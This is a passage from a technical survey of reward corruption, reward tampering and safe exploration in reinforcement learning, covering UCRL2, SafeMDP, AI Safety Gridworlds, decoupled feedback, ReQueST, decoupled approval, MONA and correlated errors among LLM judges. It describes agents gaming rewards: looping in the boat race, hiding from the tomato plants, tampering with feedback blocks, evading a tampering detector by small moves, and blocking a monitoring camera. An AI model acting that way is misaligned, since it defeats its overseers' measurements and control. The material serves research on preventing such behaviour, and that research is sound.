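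In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) call the locked-door case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untested action might lead to high reward forever or low reward forever, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. They sort earlier theory by the assumption it uses to avoid this dilemma. Most of it assumes that every error is recoverable, for example because someone resets the agent at intervals. A smaller part gives the agent prior knowledge, such as the exact safety constraint or a policy that is already safe. The least common approach, which they take themselves, lets the agent ask a mentor for help.

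### Optimism under uncertainty

Algorithms built for unknown states often use optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means the agent acts as if every option it has not tested enough were as good as its data still allow. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) justifies this on the grounds that the agent has no regret if the optimism is well placed, and otherwise quickly learns enough to avoid the option in future.

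The standard example is UCRL2, an algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. It repeats four steps:

1. For each state and action, it records the number of tries, the average reward and how often each next state followed.
2. It puts a confidence interval around each estimate, which narrows as the tries accumulate.
3. Among all the MDPs that fit inside these intervals, it finds the one in which some policy earns the highest average reward.
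4. It follows that policy until the number of tries of some action in some state has doubled, and then starts again.

The guarantee depends on the diameter D of the MDP. As Jaksch and colleagues define it, an MDP has diameter D if, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. In the form that Everitt and colleagues use, the regret after t steps is, with high probability, at most

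c · D · |S| · √(t |A| log t),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and c is a constant. The bound grows only a little faster than √t, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

The rule works, for example, when the door to a new room stays open and the robot's readings are correct. Suppose a familiar room gives a reward of 0.6 per step and the new room gives either 1 or 0. Before the robot has entered the new room, the highest reward compatible with its data is 1, so an optimistic robot goes in. If the reward is 0, it returns after one step with a regret of 0.6. A robot that never entered would lose 0.4 at every step if the new room's reward were 1.

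If the door locks, the optimistic robot still goes in and may then lose 0.6 at every step. The upper end of a confidence interval reflects what is possible, not how likely it is, so the robot would enter even if 999 out of 1,000 such rooms gave no reward. In a larger environment, an optimistic agent eventually tries every irreversible action whose best case looks better than its current policy.

UCRL2's guarantee does not cover this situation, because a trap makes the diameter infinite and the bound meaningless. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) lists the need for a finite diameter among the algorithm's main limitations. This assumption rarely holds in practice, because the designer would have to define a state space that contains only reachable states.

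Optimism fails in a different way when the room is corrupt. Suppose the door stays open and the new room pays 0, but the sensor there shows 1. The first reading matches the robot's optimistic estimate, and each further reading narrows the interval around the wrong value. The regret bound still holds for the observed reward, which the robot is maximizing, but its true regret is 0.6 per step.

Pessimism does not solve the problem either. A robot that assumed the worst about every untested room would avoid the locked one, but it would also never learn that the unknown one is harmless. Pessimism protects the robot from the corrupt room only until its first reading there. If someone pushes the robot through the door, the sensor shows 1, and a pessimistic robot that trusts its sensor has as much reason to stay as an optimistic one.

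### Low regret does not mean avoidance

It might seem that an agent with the lowest possible regret would keep out of corrupt states. Take the familiar room that pays 0.6 and a corrupt room that truly pays 1 or 0, with no way for the robot to find out which. Let x be the share of its time that the robot spends in the corrupt room. Per step, its regret is

- 0.4(1 − x) if the corrupt room pays 1, because each step in the familiar room then falls 0.4 short
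- 0.6x if the corrupt room pays 0.

As x rises, the first falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at x = 0.4.

| Time in the corrupt room | Regret per step if it pays 1 | Regret per step if it pays 0 | Worst-case regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The policy that minimizes worst-case regret therefore spends 40 percent of its time in a room whose readings are uninformative. The same calculation applies if the new room is a trap, except that 40 percent is then the probability of entering it.

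If the familiar room pays s, the robot's best share of steps in the corrupt room is 1 − s, and its worst-case regret is s(1 − s) per step. Raising s reduces this share, but even with s = 0.99 the robot still spends one step in a hundred in the corrupt room. A worse possible outcome in the corrupt room also reduces the share. If s = 0.6 and the corrupt room could pay −9 instead of 0, spending a share x of steps there would give a regret of 9.6x per step in that worst case, and the best share would fall to 4 percent.

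Other criteria lead to different behaviour. A Bayesian robot that believes the corrupt room gives a reward of 1 with probability p moves in permanently if p is above 0.6, and otherwise stays out. A robot that maximises its worst-case reward, rather than minimising its worst-case regret, always stays out, because the familiar room guarantees 0.6 per step, while spending 40 percent of the time in the corrupt room guarantees only 0.36. Designers who want the agent to avoid corrupt states therefore have to specify this explicitly, through the criterion, the comparison agent or a constraint.

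### Which optimal agent is the right standard?

The table measures regret against the fully informed policy, which goes to the corrupt room whenever that room gives a reward of 1. One could instead measure it against the best policy that never enters a corrupt state, which earns 0.6 per step in both environments. A robot that stays in the familiar room then has no regret. A robot that spends 40 percent of its time in the corrupt room has a regret of 0.24 per step if the room's reward is 0 and −0.16 if it is 1. The second value is negative because the robot earns more than the comparison policy.

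One argument for the restricted standard is that it does not penalise the agent for missing a reward it could not have discovered. The standard also matches what designers want when being in a corrupt state is itself harmful, as when an agent has taken control of its own reward channel or an advisor is no longer reliable. Some models of delegation build this standard into the environment by treating corrupt states as traps.

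However, the restricted standard can make a useless agent look perfect. If the only uncorrupted room has a reward of 0.01, a robot that sits there has no regret. The result also depends heavily on how corrupt states are defined. In a CRMDP, a state is corrupt if its corruption function changes any reward, so the standard would exclude a kitchen with a true reward of 0.8 and an observed reward of 0.79. A kitchen with a badly calibrated sensor is still worth cleaning, so the fully informed policy is the better standard in that case.

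Measuring regret against the best policy that avoids corrupt states does not make those states easier to identify either, because choosing that policy requires knowledge the agent lacks. In the building with six rooms, if rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt, the best policy that avoids them earns 5/6 per step in room 5. The regret of the RL agent in room 6 falls only from 5/6 to 4/6.

When an environment has traps, some researchers compare the agent with the best policy from its current state, as Plaut and colleagues describe. If the robot has locked itself in the worthless room, no policy can earn anything from there, so the robot incurs no further regret. This comparison measures whether the agent makes the best of its situation, but it does not count the mistake that put the agent there. Plaut and colleagues object that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.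 They instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state as the agent and need not be optimal.

### Keeping a way back

Research on safe exploration has mostly concerned traps and physical damage. Most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, the property that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a robot helicopter, which can crash and be unable to fly again. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore require the agent to preserve, with a probability that the user sets, its ability to return.

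They imagine that someone recalls the agent at a random time T. An exploration policy πₒ is δ-safe if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

E[probability of reaching s₀ from S_T under πᵣ] ≥ δ,

where s₀ is the home state, S_T is the state at the time of recall, and the average runs over the agent's belief about the transitions as well as over chance events. In the helicopter example, δ is the probability of landing safely whenever the experiment ends.

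The definition applies to policies because a list of safe states would not be enough. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state. Whether the agent gets home depends on what it does next and how often.

The same return policy must also work in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose a room has two exits, one leading home and the other to a pit. A route home exists, but entering the room is unsafe if the robot does not know which exit to take.

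Averaging the possible environments into one model is also a mistake, because it can hide a trap. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a room's door always opens from the inside and a 10 percent chance that it never does. In the averaged model, each push succeeds with probability 0.9, so a robot inside that keeps pushing is certain to get out eventually. In reality, it has a 10 percent chance of being stuck forever.

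Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use the averaged model with a penalty for uncertainty. For each state and action, the penalty is

σ = Σ E[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))],

where the sum runs over the next states s′, P(s′) is the unknown transition probability, and p(s′) is its average. They prove that the penalised model never overstates the chance of getting home. For the door above, σ is −0.18, and the chance v of getting out satisfies v = −0.18 + 0.9 + 0.1v. This gives v = 0.8, which is below the true 0.9. The calculation doubles the risk of getting stuck, an excess that Moldovan and Abbeel also found in one of their grid worlds. Their algorithm first computes the best return policy in this way, and then the best exploration policy that keeps the estimated chance of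 return above δ.

They tested it in a simulated 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, where a rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Over 15,000 steps, they measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, expressed as the entropy of its height map. Without a safety constraint, the reduction was only 3,214 because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. At δ = 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and at δ = 0.70 it was 35,975. With the averaged model but no penalty, the rover did as badly as with no constraint. Limiting risk can therefore help an agent learn more where traps are common.

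The constraint does not involve the reward, so a faulty reward signal cannot invalidate it. However, it does not keep the agent out of corrupt states. The cleaning robot can leave the shower at any time, so this definition counts staying there forever as safe.

### Expanding a known safe set

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds a requirement that the agent never enters an unsafe state. Each state s has an initially unknown safety value r(s), and the state is safe if r(s) is at or above a threshold h. The agent knows the transitions, which are deterministic, and starts in a set of states S₀ that its designers know to be safe.

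To judge a state before visiting it, the agent relies on smoothness. The safety value can change by at most L per unit of distance, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, turns noisy measurements into confidence intervals. If l(s) is the lower end of the interval at s, the agent classifies a state s′ as safe when

l(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between them. With h = 0, L = 1 per metre and a lower bound of 2.5, every state within 2.5 metres counts as safe. The algorithm, SafeMDP, enters such a state only if it can reach it from the present safe set and return through states it has also classified as safe. It then measures wherever it is most uncertain, among the safe states whose measurement might enlarge the set.

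Turchetta and colleagues compare SafeMDP with the largest set of states that any algorithm could classify as safe, starting from S₀, without visiting an unsafe state. This set excludes areas that can be reached only through unsafe states, however valuable they are, so the algorithm is not penalized for missing them. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and finds this set up to a chosen accuracy ε after finitely many measurements. Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, whereas for Moldovan and Abbeel it is the required probability of success.

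In a simulation with Martian terrain data, a rover explored an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. Within 525 measurements, SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck, and one that checked whether it could return but ignored safety attempted a forbidden slope. Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals than their theorem requires, aiming for safety at each iteration rather than jointly over the whole run, so the experiment supports the method but does not test the theorem's exact guarantee.

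SafeMDP's safety proof assumes that measurement errors have mean zero, so that they average out. If a sensor overstates safety by a fixed amount b in some area, the confidence intervals there narrow around the wrong value, and the agent may enter states whose true safety value is as low as h − b. Designers who knew b could raise the threshold h by that amount, but this would leave little to explore if b were as large as the error in the shower example.

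### Testing the two problems separately

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tests reward corruption and safe exploration separately. Each environment is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, with a reward function that the agent observes and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. The paper calls a problem a specification problem when the two functions differ and a robustness problem when they are identical.

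Two of the specification problems concern reward gaming, in which an agent exploits an error in the reward. In the boat race, a simplified version of CoastRunners, the agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise. The hidden performance function counts the agent's progress around the track. The agent can earn as much by stepping back and forth over one arrow as by racing. In the other environment, the agent gets a reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and every plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at each step. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, all the plants look watered, and it collects the maximum observed reward while they dry out.

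Safe exploration is one of the robustness problems. A robot on an island must reach a goal without touching water, which would break it and end the episode. At every step it observes the number of moves to the nearest water, and this number must stay above zero even while the robot is learning. Because one move changes the distance by at most 1, any move is safe when the observed distance is at least 2. This is SafeMDP's smoothness argument with L = 1. If the sensor read one too high, a robot right beside the water would observe a distance of 2, and its next move could take it into the water.

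The environments reset after each episode, so a robot that breaks loses at most the rest of one episode. Its regret over a million training steps could be small even if it had entered the water many times. Those accidents violate a requirement of safety during learning, but they would not show up in average performance at the end of training.

Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per environment. Both learned to obtain the observed reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden performance functions of the specification problems. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm has a mechanism for dealing with a faulty reward. They acknowledge that the test may seem unfair, because an agent cannot tell from the reward alone whether the bucket produces a false reward or is an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler.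 They reply that real designers will also make such errors, and that an agent can overcome some of them if it has other sources of information about the reward.

The approaches differ in which signals they require to be correct:

| Approach | What the agent must avoid | What it must be able to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | States with no way home | Its observations and its belief about transitions |
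| Turchetta and colleagues | Unsafe states, and states with no safe way back | Known transitions, and safety measurements that are right on average |
| Island navigation | Water | The displayed distance to water |
| Boat race and tomato watering | Exploiting a faulty reward | Not the observed reward, which is wrong by design |

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly extends the guarantees to larger or less familiar systems. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) considers an agent that, unlike the one in SafeMDP, does not know how its actions change the state, but must satisfy a constraint h(x) ≤ 0 at every step, forever. The requirement covers every policy the agent tries on the way to its final one, which the paper treats as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. The infinite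 horizon matters because a state can satisfy the constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car moving at high speed one metre from a wall has not hit it yet, but can no longer avoid it.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) offers a practical way to handle unknown transitions. The algorithm draws a finite number of candidate models of the dynamics and requires a plan to satisfy the constraints in all of them. These candidates represent all the dynamics the agent considers possible, because optimising against the worst of those is intractable. For the room with two exits, this would rule out a plan that leads home in one candidate model and into the pit in another. Vignola and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they report safe and efficient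 exploration in simulation and on real robots.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to agents that learn from human judgements. Its algorithm explores by making small changes to a policy's parameters. Each update reduces any constraint margin, the amount by which a policy satisfies a constraint, by at most half of the margin's lower confidence bound. Under the theorem's assumptions, every exploratory policy keeps a positive margin on all constraints with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates. For 1,000 updates and a δ of 0.00001, this probability is at least 99 percent.

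A guarantee of this kind still requires the margin estimates to be accurate within their stated error. If people consistently judged a harmful behaviour to be safe, more judgements would narrow the interval around the wrong margin. Plaut and colleagues remove one source of error because their agent learns from a mentor's actions and does not need to observe rewards, but it depends on the mentor instead.

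## Learning a state's reward from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. For example, the robot's only evidence about the shower comes from the wet sensor. A person in the kitchen could tell the robot that the shower is already clean, so that it no longer has to rely on that sensor.

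With decoupled feedback, an agent in one state receives information about the reward of another. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with enough of this feedback can learn every true reward exactly if the number of corrupt states is limited.

### Observation graphs

The model with decoupled feedback has a separate observed reward function R̂ₛ for each state s. When the agent is in s, it receives a pair ⟨s′, R̂ₛ(s′)⟩, where s′ is a randomly sampled state and R̂ₛ(s′) is the reward the agent observes for s′ from s. If the reward of s′ is not observable from s, R̂ₛ(s′) is blank, written #. An ordinary CRMDP is the special case in which R̂ₛ(s′) = # whenever s and s′ differ.

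An observation graph has an arrow from s to s′ whenever the agent can observe the reward of s′ from s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state has only an arrow to itself. If the robot can ask a person in the kitchen about the whole flat, arrows also run from the kitchen to the hall and the shower.

Corruption now depends on where the agent is when it receives information about rewards. A state s is corrupt if any reward observed from s is wrong. For instance, water in the robot's electronics could garble any message that arrives in the shower, whichever room the message is about, while the same message would arrive intact in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues still assume limited corruption, meaning that a known set of states is safe and at most q of the others are corrupt. Without such a limit, the No Free Lunch theorem still applies, because the agent cannot distinguish a world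 without corruption from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way.

### A two-state example

Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. It observes a reward of 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. With ordinary feedback, it has observed each state's reward only from that state, whereas with decoupled feedback it has observed both rewards from each state, and the observations from the two states agree.

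| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Ordinary feedback | Decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Possible | Possible |
| 0 and 0 | Possible if state 2 is corrupt | Impossible, since both states would be corrupt |
| 1 and 1 | Possible if state 1 is corrupt | Impossible, since both states would be corrupt |
| 1 and 0 | Impossible, since both states would be corrupt | Impossible, since both states would be corrupt |

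Ordinary feedback leaves three possible reward functions and decoupled feedback leaves one.

The agent in this example benefits because its observations agree. If it observed state 1's reward as 0 from state 1 but as 1 from state 2, it would know that one of the two states was corrupt but not which. To be guaranteed to learn the true reward in every case, the agent needs either a third state to observe from or a state that is known to be safe.

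### Conditions for learning the true reward

Theorem 19 of the paper makes this precise. It assumes that the environment class is communicating, so there are no traps, and that for every state s′ at least one of two conditions holds:

- The reward of s′ is observable from a safe state.
- The reward of s′ is observable from more than 2q states.

Some policy then learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected number of steps.

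An observation from a safe state is correct by assumption. If more than 2q states provide an observation, at most q of these observations are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right. The right ones all agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

The flat just meets the second condition if one room may be corrupt and the robot can observe all three rewards from every room. Suppose that in the shower it receives a 1 whichever room the information concerns:

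| Where the robot is | Observed reward of hall | Observed reward of kitchen | Observed reward of shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The robot also learns that the shower is the corrupt room and can ignore what it observes there. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that excludes corrupt states one by one in this way could succeed under slightly weaker conditions.

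The rest of the proof shows that the agent can collect all these observations by choosing its actions at random. In a class with diameter D, some policy reaches any given state within 2D steps at least half the time. A random walk makes the same 2D choices with probability 1/|A|^(2D), where |A| is the number of actions, so it will eventually reach the state too. Once there, it has a 1 in |S| chance of observing the reward it still needs, where |S| is the number of states. Adding up the time for all pairs of states gives an expected total of at most

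4 · D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³ steps.

For the flat, which has three rooms, three actions and D = 1, the bound is 972 steps, although a random walk would take only about 25 on average. The bound grows exponentially with the diameter. With 100 states, four actions and a diameter of 10, it is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps.

The random walk is harmless only because the theorem excludes traps. The walk tries every action in every state, so a robot that explored this way in a building with a locking door would eventually lock itself in. It also visits every corrupt state. Decoupled feedback could in principle let an agent learn about a dangerous state without going there, but the policy in the proof does not use it that way.

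### From learning to low regret

The CR agent maximises expected true reward but could still lose five sixths of the reward in the building with six rooms. By Theorem 20, the same agent has sublinear regret under the conditions of Theorem 19. It succeeds with the same decision rule because it receives better data.

The proof first constructs a simpler policy, in which the agent explores at random until it has identified the true rewards and then runs UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm for ordinary MDPs, with those rewards. Exploration adds at most N to the expected regret, because its expected length is at most N and the agent can lose at most 1 per step. UCRL2 fails with probability at most 1/√t, and a failure adds at most t to the regret, so failures add at most √t to the expected regret. The total is at most N + √t plus the regret bound of UCRL2, so it grows more slowly than t.

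The CR agent has the lowest Bayesian regret of any policy, so its Bayesian regret is no higher than this bound. If its regret grew linearly in some environment μ, its Bayesian regret would too, because the agent assigns μ a positive probability b(μ). Its Bayesian regret would then exceed the bound for large t, so its regret cannot grow linearly in any environment μ.

This argument treats one environment at a time, but in a finite class it also bounds the worst-case regret. The theorem also allows infinite classes, but b(μ) can be arbitrarily small in them, and the proof does not show that the agent's average loss falls equally fast in every environment.

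### Rewards, actions, stories and evaluations

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to four ways of learning what people want.

| Source of information | What the agent can observe from a state | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | The reward of that state only | Only if there is no corruption |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | What a person's action there implies about nearby states | Often not |
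| Stories | The value of any state a story can describe | Plausibly, by majority |
| Occasional human evaluation | A careful judgement of any chosen situation | Plausibly, from a safe state |

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent watches the actions of a person who knows the true reward. If the person chooses one action over another, the states that follow the chosen action must be at least as good. The agent can therefore learn about other states, but mostly those it can reach in a few steps, so few states may provide information about any given state's reward.

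Stories, such as news reports and novels, can describe almost any situation, and the agent can receive them in many places. In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a human occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation. If the agent receives this evaluation back in the laboratory, a single safe state can provide information about the rewards of all the others.

The last two conclusions apply to faults in the agent's senses, which depend on where the agent is. A supervisor who wrongly believes that the shower needs cleaning will give the same wrong answer in every room, so asking again elsewhere doesn't help the agent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgements and biased selections of stories require different assumptions. They expect agents that combine several sources of information to be safest, and note that people learn values from pleasure and pain,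 watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

### Misreading a person's action

Researchers have disagreed about whether CIRL agents are immune to corruption. Everitt and colleagues report the debate from informal discussions at conferences. One side argues that a CIRL agent uses its observations only as evidence about the true reward, so it has no incentive to corrupt them. The other side replies that the agent observes only a function of the true reward, the person's best action, so it is as vulnerable as an agent that observes rewards.

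Their counterexample has two states, here rooms 1 and 2. The agent can go to either room with certainty, or wait and let the person's action decide. The person's action matters only in room 2. Whenever the agent waits there, it sees the person choose the action for staying in room 2. Two hypotheses fit what it sees:

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Room the person prefers | Room 1 | Room 2 |
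| What the person does in room 2 | Tries to get to room 1 | Tries to stay in room 2 |
| Is room 2 corrupt? | Yes, the agent misreads the action | No |
| How often they end up in room 1 | Half the time | Half the time |

The hypotheses predict the same observations, so waiting longer does not help. An agent that considers corruption less likely than correct perception will conclude that the person prefers room 2 and stay there. If hypothesis 1 is true, the agent has the highest possible regret. Theorem 19 does not apply because all the evidence about both rooms comes from room 2, which may be corrupt.

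The example shows that CIRL agents are not immune, because the agent settles in a state where its evidence is wrong even though it has no wish to deceive itself. But it would be too strong to call them as vulnerable as agents with ordinary rewards, which a single inflated reading is enough to mislead. Here the false hypothesis must also correctly predict how often the two end up in room 1. If hypothesis 1 predicted that this would happen 70 percent of the time and hypothesis 2 only 50 percent, about a hundred trials would usually distinguish them. Everitt and colleagues note that their construction is much more involved than the one for ordinary rewards, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable. They derived the observation graph informally and leave open the question of a general condition for CIRL.

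### Feedback on hypothetical behaviour

A person can also judge a state that the agent has never visited, if someone can show what it would look like. In 2019, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned this into an algorithm called ReQueST. It has three stages:

1. The system learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, so that it can generate imaginary sequences of states and actions.
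2. It shows such sequences to a person, who labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their combined prediction serves as the reward.
3. When the person is satisfied with the predictions, the agent acts in the real environment by planning ahead with both models.

The algorithm generates four types of imaginary behaviour. The first maximises disagreement among the networks, because labels are most informative there. The second maximises predicted reward, to expose wrongly high predictions before an agent can exploit them. The third minimises predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states, and the fourth differs as much as possible from behaviour the person has already labelled. An additional term, with an adjustable weight, favours sequences that are realistic according to the environment model.

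Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square, near its goal, and then started from the opposite corner, near a trap. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly without visiting any state while it learned. The comparison methods, which asked for labels only on real behaviour in the training environment, did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), a plain-language account of the work, reports that the ReQueST agent had a crash rate of 0 percent but reached the goal in only about 60 to 80 percent of tests.

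Some danger remains because the system needs data to learn the environment model. In these experiments the data came from random actions, which can lead into unsafe states just as the random walk in Theorem 19 can. Reddy and colleagues reply that developers can reuse one model for many tasks or train it on safe demonstrations. Another danger is that the person judges only the imagined state, so if the model shows a cliff as level ground, even a careful evaluator will approve of walking there.

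Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users with people. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a simulated three-dimensional arena while trying to avoid its dangers. Evaluating imagined video clips took another 10 hours. In an arena with open edges, where the task was to collect apples, the method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard algorithm, and most of these falls were contractors' mistakes while recording data. The agent ate two of the three apples on average.

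In a second arena, the reward the agent received depended on the distance between two blocks, so the agent could corrupt its reward by bumping into a block. Rahtz and colleagues asked the contractors to give negative rewards near the blocks. An agent can thus learn to avoid corrupting its reward before it has done so, but only if the evaluators recognise the danger.

### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for a method that works even if the evaluators do not notice tampering. Their agent learns from approval, a person's rating of an action that already includes the action's expected long-term consequences, so it only needs to choose the action with the highest approval at each step, without adding up future rewards.

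At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for feedback on the other, the query. It then adjusts the policy using only that feedback. If the action it carried out tampers with the feedback, the error affects whichever action the agent queried.

Suppose an agent can work, which has a true approval of 1, or press a button, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the feedback. An agent that asks about the action it takes observes 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. Now suppose it draws the action and the query separately, each with even odds:

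| Action the agent takes | Feedback if it asks about working | Feedback if it asks about pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Both averages are 5 too high, but the difference between them is 1, as it should be, and the agent learns to work.

The general result requires that corruption adds a number c to the feedback that depends on the state the agent reaches but not on the query. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval of query k in state s, and π(k | s) the probability that the policy chooses k. In a policy gradient method, which shifts probability towards actions with high feedback, the expected update is proportional to

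E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into a product because the agent draws its action and its query independently. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities must still add up to 1 after any change, so the expected update is the same as without corruption. Unlike Theorem 19, this result doesn't require a safe state or an honest majority. It holds even if every state is corrupt, provided that the corruption has this form and the underlying approval is accurate.

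Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world where agents collect apples. Physical blocks in this world carry the feedback, so agents can tamper with it by moving the blocks. A neural network trained on the true rewards stood in for the human evaluator and did not penalise tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
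| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent could gain nothing by tampering, so 6 percent is roughly how often an agent disturbs the blocks without any incentive to. Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from using approval one step at a time. Decoupling then reduced the remaining tampering by half or more. Each figure averages only two training runs, though Uesato and colleagues report that tampering rates varied by less than 3 percent between runs for every method except standard reinforcement learning.

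The tampering detector worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but it failed on one that had. The agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback only for queries about themselves. If the button adds 10 only when the agent asks about pressing it, the average feedback in the example is 5 for pressing and 1 for working, so the agent learns to press. But if the agent presses only 5 percent of the time, the average for pressing is 0.5 and the agent learns to work. This fits their conjecture, which they leave for future work, that the method may remain safe if such actions are rare enough.

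A later method, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), keeps the short horizon but drops the separate query. It trains an agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. This estimate must not depend on what the action actually leads to. In one test environment, an agent can block a camera that monitors it and then collect a reward twice for the same task. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent to block the camera because doing so leads to the extra reward. MONA rewards blocking the camera only if the overseer approves of it in advance.

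MONA addresses corruption that takes several steps to set up. Farquhar and colleagues state that it does not prevent single actions that earn undeserved reward, such as flattering the evaluator, and that the agent still has an incentive to influence approval of its current action. The agent may also miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand.

### Correlated errors

A majority vote in Theorem 19 is reliable because at most q states are corrupt, and the theorem does not require their faults to be independent. But designers who estimate q from how often each sensor fails may badly misjudge it if the failures have a common cause. Suppose each of the three rooms in the flat has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. If the faults are independent, two or more rooms are corrupt in only 2.8 percent of cases. If one leaking pipe causes all the faults, all three rooms are corrupt in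 10 percent of cases, and the vote is no better than a single reading.

Researchers have measured this effect in language models that act as judges of other models' answers. Such judges are not states in a CRMDP, but developers combine their votes for the same reason. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges one adds, this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

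*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. On the main dataset, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent if their errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of this gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

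*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three developers. Each was right on 91 to 93 percent of the comparisons, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models to a larger panel of leading ones gave more independent evidence, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three models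 alone (91.5 versus 93.3 percent).

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to estimate the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. These examples play a similar role to safe states, where one reliable observation outweighs any number of corrupt ones. But Theorem 19 requires such an observation for every state whose reward the agent cannot determine by majority. The other examples have no trusted labels, so developers still have to assume that the judges make the same kinds of mistakes on them.

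## Acting on the observed reward alone

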